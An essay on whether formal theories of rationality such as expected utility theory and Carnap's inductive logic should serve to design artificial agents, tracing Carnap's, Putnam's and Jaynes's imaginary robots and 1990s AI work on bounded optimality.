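# Whether formal theories of rationality should aim at designing rational artificial agents

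## What a formal theory of rationality is and what it could be for

A formal theory of rationality is a mathematical account of how an agent ought to form beliefs and choose actions. The best-known example combines probability theory, which governs beliefs, with expected utility theory, which governs choices. The philosophers, statisticians and economists who developed it wrote mostly about people. Engineers now build artificial agents, computer systems that take in information and act on it with some independence. This raises the question of whether anyone should use an exact theory of this kind, if someone worked one out, to build a rational agent.

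A formal theory of rationality contains no account of which goals a machine should have, so a rational machine may not be preferable to an irrational one. Philosophers also disagree about what the theory is for, even when it is applied to humans.

### A worked decision

In her handbook chapter *Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma imagines deciding whether to spend a year living on a boat in the Caribbean without knowing whether it is seaworthy. Decision theory expresses her uncertainty as a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Her credence that the boat is seaworthy is 0.5. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much she values it. A year on a sound boat gets 200, a year on a storm-damaged one gets 20, and a year at home gets 100 whatever the state of the boat.

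The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(A) = Σ p(S) × u(A, S)

Here S runs over the possible states of the world, p(S) is the agent's credence in each state, and u(A, S) is the utility of what happens if she does A in that state. For the boat this gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110. Staying at home gives 100, so she should go.

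Credences must obey the probability calculus, so her credences in "seaworthy" and "not seaworthy" must add up to 1. They must also change with evidence according to a fixed rule, which philosophers call conditionalisation. Suppose we add a surveyor to Thoma's story who passes 90 per cent of seaworthy boats and 30 per cent of unseaworthy ones, and he fails this boat. Before the survey, the probability that the boat was seaworthy and would fail was 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, and the probability that it was unseaworthy and would fail was 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. Her new credence that it is seaworthy is the first figure divided by the sum of the two, 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125. The expected utility of the boat drops to 42.5, so she should stay at home. If he had passed the boat, her credence would have risen to 0.75 and the expected utility to 155.

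The same calculation gives the value of the survey. She assigns probability 0.6 to a pass and 0.4 to a fail, and she would stay at home after a fail, so her expected utility with a survey is 0.6 × 155 + 0.4 × 100 = 133, compared with 110 without one. An ideal agent would therefore give up as much as 23 units of utility for the surveyor's report.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry uses three holidays to explain the standard method for getting numbers like 200 and 20. Suppose someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We offer her a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and find the chance of Cardiff at which she is indifferent between the lottery and a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, and it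 gets 4 if they are set at 1 and 5. Because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, this method can't be used to compare two people's utilities.

The method relies on representation theorems, whose history Lara Buchak sets out in *Decision Theory*, another handbook chapter. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy certain axioms, those preferences maximise the expected value of some utility function. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive her credences from her preferences as well. One of the axioms is transitivity: if she prefers C to B and B to A, she must prefer C to A. The usual defence of it is that a person with circular preferences would pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up with what she started with, but less money.

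The proofs therefore run in the opposite direction from the boat example. Kenny Easwaran (2014) observes in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* that people who apply the theory usually start with probabilities and utilities and calculate what to prefer, while the orthodox justification starts with preferences and constructs probabilities and utilities from them. This difference matters more for machines than for humans, because a machine that nobody has built yet has no preferences from which to derive a utility function. Its designer must either write the function or set up a process that gives the machine preferences. The theorems also establish only that an agent with orderly preferences can be *described* as maximising expected utility. The agent need not store a table of utilities or calculate expected utilities.

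Expected utility theory also has critics, and rivals that differ over questions such as how to count an action's effects when someone has predicted it. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on those rivals, lists the main sources of trouble as infinite value, goods that are hard to compare, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. It still calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is rationality in choosing means to one's ends.

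### Silence about ends

The utilities of 200, 20 and 100 were inputs to the calculation, and nothing in it justified them. Suppose a different owner has insured the boat for more than it is worth and hopes to lose it, so she assigns 200 to storm damage and 20 to a sound boat. When the surveyor fails the boat, her expected utility from sailing becomes 0.875 × 200 + 0.125 × 20 = 177.5, well above the 100 for staying at home, so she should sail. The first owner stays on land after the same survey result, and both choices are fully rational by the theory's standards.

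Buchak connects this feature with the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that no desire is contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Modern theory is slightly more demanding than Hume because it requires desires to have enough structure for numbers to represent them. But Thoma stresses that this requirement only rules out certain combinations of preferences and does not restrict their content. Anyone who thinks some ends are irrational in themselves must therefore regard expected utility theory as incomplete.

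The theory allows nearly as much freedom in starting beliefs. An owner who began with a credence of 0.99 that her boat was sound would still have a credence of about 0.93 after the surveyor failed it, and would sail with a clear conscience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what it is appropriate to desire and reasonable to believe.

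An agent that conforms to expected utility theory will choose well, by its own lights, in pursuit of whatever its utility function rewards, but the theory provides no way to check whether that function is a good one. This need not be a flaw in the theory, since structural engineering does not settle where to put a bridge either. But a capable agent, unlike a bridge, acts to further its goals even when they are bad, so whoever builds such an agent needs a separate theory about goals.

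### Guiding, assessing and explaining

Even for human agents, the theory has more than one use. Thoma distinguishes using it to guide action, as when the would-be sailor does the sums to decide, from using it to assess action, as when a friend asks afterwards whether she chose rationally. The friend's verdict does not depend on whether she did any sums. If most people are bad at estimating expected utilities and do better with rules of thumb, the theory could be a poor way for them to decide but still a good standard for judging what they chose.

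Observers also use the theory to explain and predict behaviour. In 1926 Frank Ramsey proposed measuring people's degrees of belief by inferring them from their choices. Suppose someone wants a prize and does not care for its own sake how a coin lands. If she is indifferent between winning the prize on heads and winning it on tails, she believes to degree 0.5 that the coin will land heads. Later philosophers, including Donald Davidson and David Lewis, made this part of a general account of how we work out what other people think and want. Real people depart from expected utility in regular patterns, as Buchak notes, and psychologists who set out to predict behaviour have mostly used models that include these departures.

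In *Decision Theory and Rationality* (2009), José Luis Bermúdez asks whether one version of decision theory could guide, assess and explain choices all at once, and concludes that none could. Buchak (2009) lays out his case in her review of the book. The mathematics alone does not determine how to interpret utility, when to count two outcomes as different, or how an agent's choices at one time should bind her at another. Anyone who uses the theory has to answer these questions, and the three uses call for different answers.

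If utility merely summarises an agent's choices, she can use a formal theory of rationality to make her preferences more consistent, but nobody can use it to criticise a new kind of choice or explain what caused a past one. If utility measures how good outcomes really are, an assessor can use it to judge new choices, but the agent cannot use it to deliberate, because she can access goodness only through her own beliefs.

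An experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman illustrates the problem with outcomes. They asked people to imagine a disease that threatens 600 lives. Most preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving everyone. But when the same options were described in terms of deaths, so that the certain option meant losing 400 lives, most preferred the gamble. A theory for predicting choices has to treat the two descriptions of the certain option as different outcomes, even though a theory for assessing choices should treat them as the same one.

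In a case involving choice over time, someone wants to go to a bar and stay sober but knows that she will want to drink once she is there. She can stay at home, which gives her clear guidance but means missing the evening she wanted. Or she can go and keep to her resolution, which makes sense to an observer who sees her as one person over the whole evening. Bermúdez argues that this second policy cannot guide her at the bar, because either she still wants to honour the plan and is not exercising any special resolve, or she no longer wants to and nothing moves her to honour it.

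Bermúdez then argued that the uses are not separable, because the only reason to conform to the theory is that beliefs and desires are what we deliberate with. He concluded that a version that cannot guide deliberation has no authority as a standard of assessment, and so no version can do any of the jobs. Buchak finds most of the first argument convincing but doubts this last step, and she seems right to. Bermúdez's own cases depend on assessors using facts that the deliberating agent does not have. If assessors may do that, the authority of an assessment cannot rest wholly on its usefulness in deliberation. And if the uses are separable, we can ask how well the theory serves some further purpose without first showing that it serves all the old ones.

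Brian Weatherson's *The End of Decision Theory* rejects the assumption that decision theory is meant to improve our decisions. He argues that it describes how a certain idealised decider decides, and that this description is useful because it helps explain real behaviour. On his view, we should not imitate this decider, since much of what it does makes sense only because it differs from us. Mark Colyvan's *Idealisations in normative models* (2013) makes a related comparison between many so-called norms of rationality and the physicist's assumption that fluids are incompressible, which simplifies the work but which nobody believes is true of water.

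In *Ties*, a chapter on knowledge and choice, Weatherson (2024) describes a shopper choosing from a shelf of near-identical cans of chickpeas, any of which has a tiny chance of being bad. The shopper could compare the risk and the effort of reaching for each can, but he takes the nearest one and ignores the risk. Weatherson thinks this is rational because choosing carefully takes computation and investigation and would reduce the shopper's peace of mind. Trying to copy an ideal agent can also lead to bad outcomes. In a review of *Realistic Decision Theory*, Adam Morton (2005) warns that theories of ideal rationality can require steps that we are able to take but that turn out badly unless we follow them with steps we are unable to take. For example, a beginner at chess can copy a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but may not be able to find the later moves that make it work.

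Weatherson is writing about people, and his argument may not all apply to machines, since an engineer has some say in how far a machine falls short of the ideal. But every computer takes time and energy to compute, and the calculation grows quickly. Savage wanted the list of possible states to include everything that might matter to the agent. Thoma remarks that by this standard her two-column boat problem is hopelessly underspecified, since she would also care about many other things, such as exactly how much money she had. A machine would also have to leave things out. What it should leave out is a question for research on bounded optimality, the search for the best program that can run on a given machine.

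### Building agents with the theory

Formal theories of rationality also have an established use in designing artificial agents. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers in computer science and AI typically regard the computations in their systems as approximations to some rationally justified computation. Designing an agent differs from guiding one's own choices because the person who applies the theory is not the agent that acts.

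Thoma, in work on artificial agents that decide on people's behalf, shows that the attitude to risk it makes sense to program can depend on whom the agent stands in for. If a system must choose between a certain benefit of 100 and an even chance of 250 or nothing, a single user might reasonably take the 100. A manufacturer or regulator looks at ten thousand such choices together, and if they are independent, taking the gamble each time will almost certainly yield an average close to 125. From that perspective, it makes sense to program risk neutrality, which ranks gambles by their average payoff alone. Expected utility theory does not settle whether the agent should stand in for the user or the manufacturer, and Thoma objects that designers have implemented risk neutrality largely without asking this question.

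A designer can use a formal theory of rationality in several ways. One is as a *specification*, where the designer builds the agent to carry out, or approximate, what the theory prescribes. For example, the designer of a machine that decides each morning whether a ferry sails might give it credences about the weather and utilities for delays and accidents, and program it to calculate the expected utility of sailing.

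She might instead test many crude rules, such as "sail if the wind is below 25 knots", against ten years of weather records and give the machine the one with the highest average utility. The machine calculates no expectations and has few beliefs, if any. Here the theory is a *design standard* that the designer uses to judge the finished agent.

Or she might inherit a machine that somebody else made by a process neither of them fully understands. She can still ask what it acts as if it wanted, whether its choices are consistent, and what it would do in weather it has never encountered. She can use the theory as a *source of understanding* without using it to design the machine or grade it. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* argues for this use even with superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. Such systems are unlikely to simply compute the expected utility of every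 possible action and take the best, if only because they may have to think about how to think. Decision theory may still help people understand how goal-directed behaviour arises from a mixture of heuristics and parts.

Large language models, the text-trained systems behind current chatbots, make this use especially relevant. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that these models do not appear to rest on formal theories of reasoning. It leaves open whether cognitive science can now do without such theories or still needs them to explain what happens inside systems that nobody can read directly.

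The theory's uses as a specification, a design standard and a source of understanding correspond roughly to guiding, assessing and explaining. Bermúdez's work gives some reason to expect that a version of the theory suited to one use will fit another badly. Disputes about whether the theory should serve AI often depend on which use the disputants have in mind. A proof that no computer could perform the prescribed calculations is an objection to the theory as an exact specification, but the designer who grades her ferry rules by average utility can accept the proof and keep using the theory as her standard. Someone who warns that a perfect maximiser with a badly chosen utility function would do terrible harm is arguing against building such a machine, and relies on the theory to understand what it would do.

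## The imaginary robot in inductive logic, 1945–1976

Inductive logic is the attempt to state exact rules for how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked on it from the early 1940s until his death in 1970. In 1962 he explained its purpose by asking readers to imagine designing a robot with rational beliefs. A year later Hilary Putnam published a proof that there are things no such machine could do. The physicist Edwin Jaynes used his own imaginary robot to derive the rules of probability. In each case the designer builds the rule for forming beliefs into the robot, so these are clear examples of using the theory as a specification.

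### Choosing a rule for learning

In 1945 Carnap argued that people use the word "probability" for two things. One is how often something happens in the long run, which we learn by observation. The other is the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis, which he took to be a matter of logic once someone has chosen a language for describing the world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains Carnap's approach with four objects and one property. If the objects are balls in an urn, each either black or white, there are 16 ways to colour them. Suppose we give each colouring the same starting probability and then draw three black balls. Two colourings remain, one with a black fourth ball and one with a white, still equally probable. The chance that the fourth ball is black is therefore 1/2, as it was at the start, so a robot using this rule would never learn anything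 about the undrawn balls from the ones it had drawn.

In 1950 Carnap proposed a different measure. It gives each possible number of black balls, from zero to four, a probability of 1/5, and divides that probability equally among the colourings with that number. The colouring with four black balls gets 1/5, and each of the four colourings with a single white ball gets 1/20. After three black draws, the chance that the fourth ball is black is (1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5.

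Carnap did not claim that this measure was the best one. In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952) he made it one member of an infinite family:

P(next observation is of type i) = (n_i + λ/k) / (n + λ)

Here n is the number of observations so far, n_i is how many of them were of type i, k is the number of types, and λ is a non-negative number that the user picks. Suppose there are two types, black and white, and three of the first four balls were black. With λ = 0, the probability that the next ball is black is 3/4, the same as the observed frequency. With λ = 2, it is (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) = 2/3. As λ grows, the probability approaches 1/2. In effect, the formula adds λ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the types, to the real ones.

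The choice of λ can change what a robot does. If a ticket costs 70 cents and pays a dollar when the next ball is black, a robot that maximises expected money will buy it at λ = 0 and refuse it at λ = 2. After 300 black balls in 400 draws, the two values of λ give probabilities of 0.75 and about 0.749, so λ matters most when a robot has little experience.

Carnap's axioms do not determine the value of λ. One of them, regularity, requires that every possible state of affairs start with a probability above zero. This excludes λ = 0, which would give a second black ball a probability of 1 after a single black ball. Another requires the robot's probabilities to approach the observed frequencies in the long run, which excludes an infinite λ. Every positive finite value satisfies the axioms, so whoever designs the robot has to choose one.

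In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner exchanges when she finds one she likes better. The philosopher John Lenz objected in 1956 that a method's past success is a reason to keep it only if we assume that what worked in the past will go on working. French (2015), in *Philosophy as Conceptual Engineering*, follows the exchange through Carnap's unpublished papers. Carnap answered with the example of an urn from which someone has drawn 80 black balls and 20 white ones. If she decides that she would bet on black at odds of three to one, a probability of 0.75, she has already chosen the general rule with λ = 20, because (80 + 10) / (100 + 20) = 0.75. Carnap regarded both the bet and the rule as decisions, neither of which contains a prediction about the urn.

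Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, wrote to Carnap that this missed the difficulty. Someone who justifies her choice of saw has to mention facts about it, such as the hardness of the steel, and Hempel asked why choosing an inductive method would be different. By 1957 Carnap thought that rational reasons alone probably could not determine the choice. He suggested that a parameter such as λ might measure a feature of a person's temperament, such as caution.

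### Carnap's robot

*The Aim of Inductive Logic* (1962) approaches the problem through decision theory. Carnap distinguished empirical decision theory, which studies the credences and choices of real people, from rational decision theory, which studies those of an ideally rational agent. He gave the ideal agent an infallible memory and remarked that such assumptions are far from the truth for a human being but much closer to it for a robot with organs for perceiving, remembering, processing data, deciding and acting.

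A person who asks what to believe already has beliefs, and a psychologist can study where they came from. A robot that has not yet been switched on has no beliefs, so its designer must choose what it will believe before it has any evidence and how it will respond to every body of evidence it might meet. This amounts to choosing a rule, and facts about human psychology do not determine which rule to choose.

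Carnap set four requirements for a rational robot's credences:

- They must be coherent, so that nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose.
- They must also be strictly coherent, so that nobody can offer it a set of bets on which it might lose and cannot win.
- They must change by conditionalisation on what it observes.
- Its initial credences must be symmetrical, so that swapping the names of two individuals in a hypothesis makes no difference to its probability.

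These requirements apply only to beliefs and, like expected utility theory, leave open what the robot should want.

Carnap also distinguished credence from *credibility*. A credence is the robot's degree of belief at a particular time. Its credibility function gives the credence it would have on any total body of evidence, and so describes a permanent disposition to form beliefs. Suppose robot A has λ = 2 and has seen two balls, both black, while robot B has λ = 20 and has seen 80 black balls in 100. Both have a credence of 0.75 that the next ball will be black. If each then draws a white ball, A's credence drops to 0.6, while B's drops only to about 0.744. The robots had the same credence before this draw but different credibility functions, and Carnap thought we should judge an agent's rationality by its credibility function.

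Carnap could insist on symmetry because he distinguished credibility from credence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, he required symmetry of credibility but allowed that a rational agent's credences might lack it, since she may have learned something about one ball and not another. Statisticians call the symmetry assumption exchangeability. Spielman (1976) returned to the robot in *Carnap's robot and inductive logic*, published in the same issue of the *Journal of Philosophical Logic* as his paper on exchangeability and randomness.

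Carnap also used the robot to reply to Hempel. He held that a rule's rationality, unlike its success, does not depend on which world the robot is in. The designer can therefore assess a rule by working out how it would behave in many conceivable worlds, without knowing which one is real.

This is a good reply if the aim is to say what rationality is, but it is less good as advice to a designer. The four requirements together still allow any positive finite λ, and Carnap had pointed out in 1950 that for any two inductive methods there are possible worlds in which the first does better than the second. A designer who wants her robot to do well in this world therefore has good reason to use what she knows about it, which raises Hempel's question again.

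### Putnam's proof

Putnam took the idea of a machine more literally. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reconstructs his argument from an essay and a radio address, both published in 1963. Putnam proposed thinking of a system of inductive logic as the design for a computer that extrapolates regularities from data. If there were one correct degree of confirmation, a machine that used it would be the cleverest possible learning machine. Putnam set out to prove that no such machine can exist.

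Putnam placed two conditions on the machine. First, it must eventually learn any computable pattern, meaning any sequence that some program could write out. After enough observations, the probability it assigns to the correct next item must rise above 1/2 and stay there. Putnam reasoned that human scientists would eventually find such a pattern, so a faithful reconstruction of their methods must find it too. Second, the machine's own predictions must be computable, because otherwise no one could follow its method.

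To show that the conditions conflict, take any machine with computable predictions and build a sequence against it. Ask for the probability that the next ball is black. If the answer is above 1/2, make the next ball white, and otherwise make it black. Show the machine the ball and repeat. Against Carnap's rule with λ = 2, the sequence begins like this:

| Ball | Seen so far | Machine's probability of black | Actual colour |
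|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nothing | 1/2 | black |
| 2 | 1 black | 2/3 | white |
| 3 | 1 black, 1 white | 1/2 | black |
| 4 | 2 black, 1 white | 3/5 | white |
| 5 | 2 black, 2 white | 1/2 | black |
| 6 | 3 black, 2 white | 4/7 | white |

The machine never gives the actual colour a probability above 1/2. But the sequence is computable, because a program can run the machine, read off each prediction and print the opposite colour. So the machine fails to learn a computable pattern. The construction assumes only that the machine's predictions are computable, so it works against every such machine. Logicians call it a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list contains all the real numbers.

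*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg 2026) adds a measure of how badly the machine predicts. A predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so a probability of 1/2 means a loss of one bit and a probability of 1 means no loss. The machine loses at least one bit per ball on its own diagonal sequence. A simple program written for that sequence loses none, so the gap between them grows without limit.

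The sequence in the table simply alternates between black and white. Carnap's rule misses this pattern because symmetry makes the rule count colours and ignore their order. A better machine could track which colour tends to follow which, and would soon predict the alternation. The same construction would produce another, more complicated sequence that the better machine would fail to predict.

Carnap replied that his published methods did not assume any order among the individuals. For ordered data he was willing to consider only laws of finite span, in which each outcome depends on a fixed number of outcomes just before it. One of Putnam's examples was a law that all prime-numbered positions are red, and Carnap said that no physicist would take it seriously. Putnam thought that scientists could establish such a law if it were true, and that an adequate inductive logic must be able to do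 the same.

Carnap's reply does not help with alternating colours, which follow a law of span one, although he accepted that inductive logic would eventually have to deal with order. The reply is more persuasive about prime numbers, because a designer may reasonably decide that her robot need not look for patterns that nobody expects to meet. But she then gives up the claim that the robot is a universal learner, which is the claim Putnam was attacking.

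### What the proof leaves open

Putnam thought his proof did not apply to another method, in which scientists propose hypotheses one after another and the machine predicts with the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If anyone ever proposes the true hypothesis, and it is computable, the machine will eventually settle on it for good. In his reply, Carnap was open to the idea that acceptance might depend in this way on which hypotheses people have proposed.

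Sterkenburg argues that this method has no advantage over Carnap's, because it works only when somebody outside the machine supplies the hypotheses. If the machine has to generate them itself, the proof applies again, since no program can produce a complete list of the computable hypotheses. If we let the machine get them from outside, we should let a machine that works with probabilities do the same.

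Suppose a designer gives such a machine three hypotheses with equal starting probabilities: every ball is black, the colours alternate starting with black, or a fair coin decides each colour. Drawing black, white, black, white rules out the first hypothesis. Those four draws have a probability of 1 under the second hypothesis and 1/16 under the third. The machine now has a credence of 16/17 that the colours alternate, and gives a probability of about 0.97 to black on the fifth draw. But if the draws instead repeated the pattern black, black, white, the machine would rule out the first two hypotheses and treat the draws as coin tosses for ever.

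For every computable pattern, someone can build a machine that learns it, but no single computable machine can learn them all. Sterkenburg, borrowing an idea from Kevin Kelly and colleagues, calls this approach a universal *architecture*, a recipe that produces a suitable machine once the designer has chosen the hypotheses. Ray Solomonoff's 1964 prediction method covers every computable pattern, but it is uncomputable. On one horn of the dilemma in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), this makes the method useless for designing optimal artificial agents.

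Putnam also wanted the machine to have a language rich enough for all of empirical science, which creates a further difficulty. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) examine languages that include arithmetic, which scientific hypotheses generally need. An influential 1982 system by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir gives probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic. If a formula of arithmetic could define the system's probabilities, then arithmetic could also define its own truths, as the arithmetical sentences with probability 1. Alfred Tarski had proved that this is impossible. Since arithmetic can define every computable function, no computer could calculate the probabilities either.

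Gaifman and Snir avoided the problem by requiring only that the probabilities of simple empirical statements be definable. Mercier and colleagues object that this gives up the expressive power that arithmetic was included to provide. Their own weaker system, based on provability rather than truth, makes the probabilities definable in arithmetic but still not computable.

These results count against an inductive logic meant to be a complete specification for every robot. They are a much smaller problem for a designer with a limited task. She can choose a language and a set of hypotheses that a computer can handle, provided she accepts that her choice determines what the robot can learn.

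### Jaynes's robot

While Carnap asked which credences a robot should start with, Jaynes asked why its degrees of belief should obey the rules of probability at all. In the opening chapter of *Probability theory* (2003), published five years after his death, Jaynes introduces a robot and asks what properties we would want its reasoning to have.

*Basic desiderata (Jaynes)* (2012) summarises Jaynes's requirements for the robot. It must represent degrees of plausibility by real numbers, and its reasoning must broadly agree with common sense. It must also be consistent. If it can reach a conclusion by more than one route, every route must give the same result, and it must use all the relevant evidence. Jaynes added that it must assign the same plausibilities whenever it has the same knowledge.

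Jaynes's argument relies mainly on the requirement that different ways of calculating a plausibility give the same answer. Suppose the robot must work out how plausible it is that three claims are all true. It gives the first a plausibility of 0.4, the second 0.6 if the first is true, and the third 0.8 if the first two are true. It can combine the first two numbers and then bring in the third, or combine the last two and then bring in the first. If it averages the numbers, it gets 0.65 the first way and 0.55 the second. If it multiplies them, it gets 0.192 both ways. Jaynes showed that, given some assumptions about smoothness, any rule that passes this test is multiplication, perhaps on a different scale. A similar argument about a claim and its denial leads to the rule that their probabilities add up to 1.

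In *How Does the Brain Do Plausible Reasoning?* Jaynes concluded that the equations of probability theory are the only set of rules that is both consistent and in line with common sense. The argument doesn't depend on bets or long-run frequencies, so it can persuade people who reject both as a basis for probability. It fixes how a robot's plausibilities must relate to one another, but not their starting values. Every value of λ that Carnap's axioms allow also satisfies Jaynes's rules.

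His requirement about equal states of knowledge goes further, but the designer still has to decide what the robot knows before the first draw. The robot will never learn if she tells it to treat all 16 colourings of the four balls as equally probable, but it will if she tells it to treat the five totals that way.

### Norms or blueprints

These robots were imaginary, though a reader today could easily take them for early designs of artificial intelligence. Carnap did mention building one. He wrote that thinking about a robot's design would help us find rules of rationality, which we could then use both to construct a robot and to advise people. French points out that "will help" became "might help" in the version of the paper published in 1971. In his view, Carnap was indeed engaged in engineering, but with logical systems rather than circuits. That seems right, since the 1962 paper gives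 a robot's designer a set of requirements, but she still has to find the λ.

Putnam came closer to treating the learning machine as a real computer, since his proof depends on what a computer can calculate. He also suggested a constructive problem for inductive logic, which was to find a rule that can learn any hypothesis on a list ordered from simple to complex and that always prefers the simplest one that fits the data. But he used the learning machine mainly to show that Carnap's programme could not succeed.

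Jaynes justified representing plausibility by real numbers on the practical ground that the robot's circuits would have to store it as some physical quantity, such as a voltage. Yet he used his rules to reach a conclusion about human statisticians, whose use of Bayes' theorem he wanted to defend. The computer scientist Toffoli (2004) reviewed the book in *Maxwell's daemon, the Turing machine, and Jaynes' robot*, a title that aptly groups the robot with two other imaginary devices. Like Jaynes, James Clerk Maxwell used his demon, which sorts fast molecules from slow ones, and Alan Turing used his machine, which has an endless tape, to make an argument exact.

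In a 1963 letter about Carnap's paper, Leonard Savage, whose theorem derives credences from preferences, wrote that if he were going to build a robot, he would give it his own present credences. That robot would start with everything Savage had learned, including his mistakes, whereas Carnap's would start with no experience and a rule that its designer could defend without appealing to experience. Savage doubted that this was possible, because he suspected that even naming individuals and their attributes takes some knowledge of the world.

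## Rationality as a design standard in AI, 1987–1998

Carnap and Jaynes wrote about imagined robots that held beliefs, but nobody considered how long those robots would take to calculate a probability. By the late 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence had real machines that had to act before the world changed. Some of these researchers turned to the economists' theory of rational choice, but soon found that no real machine could do the calculations it required. Several of them therefore used the theory to choose among machines instead of requiring a machine to follow it.

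### From logic to economics

Jon Doyle, a computer scientist at MIT, claimed in *Rationality and its Roles in Reasoning* (1992) that the economic theory of rationality promised to equal mathematical logic in its importance for mechanised reasoning. By the economic theory he meant preferences, utilities and, where there is uncertainty, expected utility. Many of his colleagues took logic as their standard of good thinking, and held that a program should have consistent beliefs and draw only valid inferences.

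A program can draw endless valid inferences, many of them worthless. From "the ferry is late", for example, it can infer "the ferry is late or it is Tuesday". Doyle pointed out that a worthless inference can have the same logical form as a valuable one, so a program can't use logic alone to choose between them. Programmers added heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help, but they rarely defined what "help" meant. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, had proposed in 1982 that an agent will select an action if it knows that the action leads to one of its goals. That principle doesn't settle what to do when two actions lead to the same goal but one takes more time or resources, or when two goals conflict.

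Doyle proposed treating inference as a kind of action, so that a reasoner should carry out whichever available reasoning steps have the highest utility. In his account, logic describes the possible steps and economics provides the criterion for choosing among them.

This would change how designers justify some ordinary parts of a reasoning program. One is the default rule, an assumption the program makes until something contradicts it, such as that shops are open on weekdays. For Doyle such a rule is a decision made in advance, and a designer should adopt it if the effort it saves outweighs the harm from occasional mistakes. Another is the revision of beliefs. When two beliefs turned out not to be both true, most programs of the time gave up as few beliefs as they could. Logic offers no reason to do this, but economics does, because a discarded belief may take a lot of work to derive again.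 Economics also gives a reason to care which belief is discarded, and Doyle complained that the standard method, which he had helped to develop, picked one arbitrarily. He even allowed that a program might rationally leave a contradiction in place if finding and removing it would take too long.

He also separated an artificial agent's preferences from those of its designer, its users and bystanders. The designer may write down the agent's preferences incorrectly, or deliberately give it preferences different from her own, as when she builds two programs to compete with each other. The agent may also change its own preferences as it gains experience.

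### The cost of calculating

The calculation grows quickly with the number of possible states, and a machine that tracks only 30 yes-or-no facts about its surroundings has more than a billion states to consider. An essay on bounded optimality published by Edge gives the example of a pedestrian in the path of a car. A correct decision to pull him clear is of little use if it takes more than a few seconds.

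The economist Herbert Simon had raised this problem in 1955. He wanted to replace the "global rationality of economic man" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*) with behaviour that suits the information and computing power organisms have. His best-known suggestion was satisficing, in which the agent sets a level of success that would be good enough and takes the first option that reaches it. This saves a lot of searching, but Tash (1994), in *Formal Rationality and Limited Agents*, objected that setting the level well is a decision problem that may be no easier than the original one.

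Doyle illustrated the effect of limited time with an agent that can either flip a coin or calculate the best choice. With unlimited time, it should calculate. It should flip the coin if it is choosing between two options, the calculation will miss the deadline, and a late answer is worth no more than a wrong one. The coin then has an even chance of giving the right answer, while the calculation has no chance of giving it in time.

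Doyle therefore distinguished *explicitly* rational choices, which an agent reaches by calculating and comparing, from *implicitly* rational ones, which are the best available however the agent came to make them. A traveller who copies a better-informed companion can choose rationally without thinking much. A soldier who drops to the ground at the whistle of a shell can too, since ducking takes little effort and stopping to estimate the danger could kill him. Doyle recommended that AI researchers look for implicitly rational procedures first and have the machine calculate expected utilities only where they could find nothing as good.

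### Four kinds of rationality

To work out how a designer should recognise a good procedure, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian asked in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) which property AI researchers should try to give their systems. A designer had to be able to prove that her system had the property, and the property had to be worth having in practice. Russell and Subramanian considered four candidates, and a game of chess played against the clock shows how they differ.

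*Perfect rationality* means acting at every instant to maximise expected utility, given the information received so far. No machine can play chess like this, because the instant passes while the machine is still choosing a move.

An agent has *calculative rationality* if it eventually produces the choice that would have been right when deliberation began. One example is a program that searches every line of play to the end of the game. Russell and Subramanian remark that such a program may take 10^50 times too long, in which case it loses on time before it chooses a move.

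*Metalevel rationality* means choosing the best combination of computation and action, so that the machine computes only what is worth computing. In 1971 the statistician I. J. Good had described this as maximising expected utility while accounting for the time and other resources that deliberation uses. But choosing what to compute is itself a computation, and often a harder one than choosing an action. Programmers had done well with rough versions, such as rules that limit how far ahead a chess program searches, but they had no theory for working out which rough version was best.

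*Bounded optimality* applies to the program as a whole. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would do better in the same environment. Eric Horvitz had used the term in 1987 for getting the most value out of computation, given the problems a system can expect and the limits on its reasoning.

Russell and Subramanian made the idea exact. Let M be the machine, L_M the set of programs it can run, and E a set of possible environments, each with a probability p(e). Running program l on machine M in environment e produces a complete history of what happens, h(l, M, e), and a utility function U gives every history a number. The value of the program is

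V(l, M, E) = Σ p(e) × U(h(l, M, e))

and the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all l in L_M

This is the expected-utility formula from the boat decision, with programs in place of actions. The designer chooses the program, and U defines her problem.

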